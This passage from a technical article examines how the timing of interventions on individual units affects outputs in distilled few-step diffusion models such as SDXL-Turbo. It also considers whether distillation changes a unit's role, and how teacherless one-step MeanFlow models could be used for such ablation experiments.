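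With the original SDXL weights, the direct effect is seven times smaller with 50 steps than with four, almost entirely because the dose is smaller. Dividing each effect by its dose makes the two values nearly equal. The same adjustment matters later in the run. At a noise level near 4, a direct push had an effect of 0.039 in four-step SDXL-Turbo and 0.0040 in 50-step SDXL. Dividing by the doses, 60% and 8% respectively, reduces that tenfold gap to a factor of about 1.3.

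Lee and colleagues interpret the weaker effects in longer runs as a sign that the remaining steps absorb the change. Absorption explains only part of the weakening, because each step in a longer run also passes on less of the change.

Retention avoids this problem because it divides by the change that actually entered the state. It also corrects for the size of the push, which may have differed between SDXL-Turbo and SDXL because the researchers set it by how far the attention edit moved the prediction in the same model. The table's gap between 0.0251 and 0.0088 in the four-step runs therefore doesn't show that the Turbo weights preserve a change better.

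Lee and colleagues report retention only for SDXL-Turbo with four steps and SDXL with 50. Measuring it for SDXL with four steps and SDXL-Turbo with 16 would help separate the effect of the weights from that of the schedule. Both controls use a model outside its normal range of steps, so the researchers call them diagnostic and don't claim that they isolate the cause.

### Timing still matters with four steps

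The same experiments show that the same kind of intervention can still have very different effects at different steps of a four-step model. The table gives the final effect of applying the attention edit at only one step.

| Model | Step 1 (noise 14.6) | Step 2 (4.1) | Step 3 (1.6) | Step 4 (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| SD-Turbo | −0.001 | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
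| SDXL-Lightning | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| Hyper-SDXL | 0.030 | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.020 |

In SDXL-Turbo, the edit works best at the last step and has no significant effect at the first. In SDXL-Lightning and Hyper-SDXL, it works best at the second. All three models come from SDXL and used the same four noise levels, so differences in dose can't explain the different patterns. SDXL-Turbo generated smaller images than the other two, which may have contributed. Even so, a unit's most important step in one distilled model may not be its most important step in another.

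Single-step effects also don't add up reliably in a four-step run. In a different test on SDXL-Turbo, Lee and colleagues replaced most of the masked prediction with background content copied from elsewhere in the photograph. They kept the attention edit on at all four steps and measured in decibels how closely the result matched the true background (higher is better). Making this replacement at only the first step improved the score by 1.35 decibels, and making it at only the second improved it by 2.68. Making it at both improved the score by 2.85, far less than the sum of 4.03. Decibels are logarithmic, so the gains aren't expected to add exactly, but correcting the first step added only 0.17 decibels once the second was corrected.

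Timing also matters for features in the four-step model FLUX.1[schnell]. Mazur and colleagues found that the main influence on its image features shifts from the prompt to the image during denoising.

Gandikota and Bau looked at when the clean prediction begins to resemble the finished image. In the distilled models, much of the structure was present after the first step, whereas SDXL needed about 30% of its steps to reach a similar point. These are close as fractions of the run, since one step out of four is 25%. They are also fairly close in noise level. On the schedules Lee and colleagues used, the second of four steps starts at a noise level of 4.08, and 30% of the way through 50 steps the level is about 3.4. The more important difference is that a distilled model predicts a structured image from almost pure noise, where its parent's prediction is still blurry.

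One experiment tested the first step's influence directly by running that step with SDXL and the remaining steps with a distilled model. This restored much of the variety that distillation had removed. The Fréchet inception distance to real photographs, where lower is better, was 15.5 for the distilled model, 12.7 for SDXL and 10.8 for the combination. The two networks therefore produce states similar enough for the distilled model to continue from SDXL's output.

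The loss of variety also affects how researchers should test units. If a student draws nearly the same dog from every seed, 100 seeds provide fewer than 100 distinct contexts. A unit that matters only for dogs lying down might appear irrelevant because the student rarely draws them. More varied prompts would help, but more seeds for the same prompt might not.

### Does distillation change what a unit does?

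A student often starts as a copy of its parent. In *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* (2023), the one-step generator has the parent's architecture without the timestep input, and before training it computes

$$G(z) = D(z,\,T-1)$$

where $D$ is the parent's denoiser, which outputs the clean prediction, and $T-1$ is its noisiest timestep. At this noise level, the parent predicts a blurry average. Training has to turn the blur into a finished picture in a single pass, so the network must take over work that the parent does at later steps. Some units probably take on extra jobs as a result, while others may keep the job they had at a particular noise level.

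Zheng and Yang (*Diffusion Models Are Innate One-Step Generators*, 2024) argue that the original multi-step model already has much of what one-step generation requires. They recorded the outputs of its convolutional layers during a 256-step run and found that layers deep in the U-Net were generally most active near the start, while shallow layers were most active near the end. They suggest that a one-step model can work by activating these layers together.

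Their measurements only partly support this, because they rescaled each layer's output to run from 0 to 1 during generation. A layer whose output varied by 1% would look as changeable as one whose output doubled. The curves show when each layer peaks, but not whether it is nearly inactive the rest of the time.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Zheng and Yang trained one-step students on small photographs from CIFAR-10, using a discriminator and not requiring the students to copy each of the parent's images. Freezing most of the convolutional layers, which hold 85.8% of the parameters, gave a Fréchet inception distance of 1.54, compared with 1.66 when all the layers were trained. Lower is better, so most of the parent's weights could stay unchanged without any loss of quality.

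But a unit's role may still change even when the weights are frozen. Distillation still adjusted the students' normalisation layers, which can affect when a unit switches on, as in the earlier example of adaptive layer normalisation.

The training objective also affects how much the weights must change during distillation. *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that freezing the convolutional layers works poorly in consistency distillation, which requires the student to reproduce its teacher's output for each input. A result about units in a student trained with a discriminator may therefore not apply to a student trained by consistency distillation from the same teacher.

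Starting the student as a copy of its parent makes it easier to compare their units directly. Unit 137 in a layer of the student begins as unit 137 in the same layer of the parent, whereas two separately trained networks have no such correspondence. An experimenter could therefore apply the earlier tests for a stable role across the two networks instead of across denoising steps.

For a one-step student, this comparison is natural only at the highest noise level, because the student normally receives no other. If the student's unit also does work that the parent does in later steps, its effect would include changes that are missing from the unit's effect in the parent's first step. The experimenter could look for those changes by ablating the parent's unit in later windows. For a four-step student, the experimenter could make the comparison at each of its four noise levels.

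### One-step models without a teacher

Some newer models learn to generate in one step without copying a many-step model. *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025) introduces one such method, MeanFlow. An ordinary flow model learns the direction and speed in which the state should move at each moment, called its velocity $v$. A MeanFlow network learns the average velocity over a whole interval. Here time runs from $t=0$ at the image to $t=1$ at pure noise, and the average from $t$ back to an earlier time $r$ is

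$$u(z_t,r,t)=\frac{1}{t-r}\int_r^t v(z_\tau,\tau)\,d\tau, \qquad z_r=z_t-(t-r)\,u(z_t,r,t)$$

The second formula gives an exact jump from one state to another. With $t=1$ and $r=0$, it turns noise into a finished image in one pass.

Computing the integral during training would be impractical. Multiplying the first formula by $t-r$ and differentiating with respect to $t$ gives an equivalent condition without an integral:

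$$u = v-(t-r)\,\frac{du}{dt}$$

*Preconditioned One-Step Generative Modeling for Bayesian Inverse Problems in Function Spaces* (2026) explains that training with this condition replaces the unknown velocity $v$ with the difference between a noise sample and a real training example. The target therefore comes from data and noise, and the method needs no teacher.

In a one-step MeanFlow model, an ablation that shifts $u$ by $\delta u$ changes the image by exactly that amount, apart from the sign, so the effect is as direct as in a GAN. If the same model takes five equal jumps, an ablation at the first jump changes the state by only 20% of $\delta u$, and the network then processes the altered state four more times. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) notes that one step is enough in principle when the network has learned the true average velocity. Using more steps to compensate for an imperfect network makes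 a unit's effect depend on the step again.

The network also receives two times, the start and end of the jump, so a unit's role may depend on both. A unit that helps place a tree in a jump from noise to image might do something else in a short jump from the same starting noise. A result from one-step generation may therefore not hold when the same model uses several steps.

This flexibility would make MeanFlow useful for measuring what repeated steps add to a unit's effect. When $r$ approaches $t$, the average velocity becomes the ordinary velocity, so one network can act as both a one-step generator and a many-step flow model. An experimenter could ablate a unit and generate from the same starting noise in one, four and 50 jumps. Unlike a comparison between SDXL-Turbo and SDXL, this would keep the weights fixed, and the model would have trained on both long and short jumps. The experimenter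 would still need to record the immediate effect of each ablation, because the unit may respond differently to jumps of different lengths.
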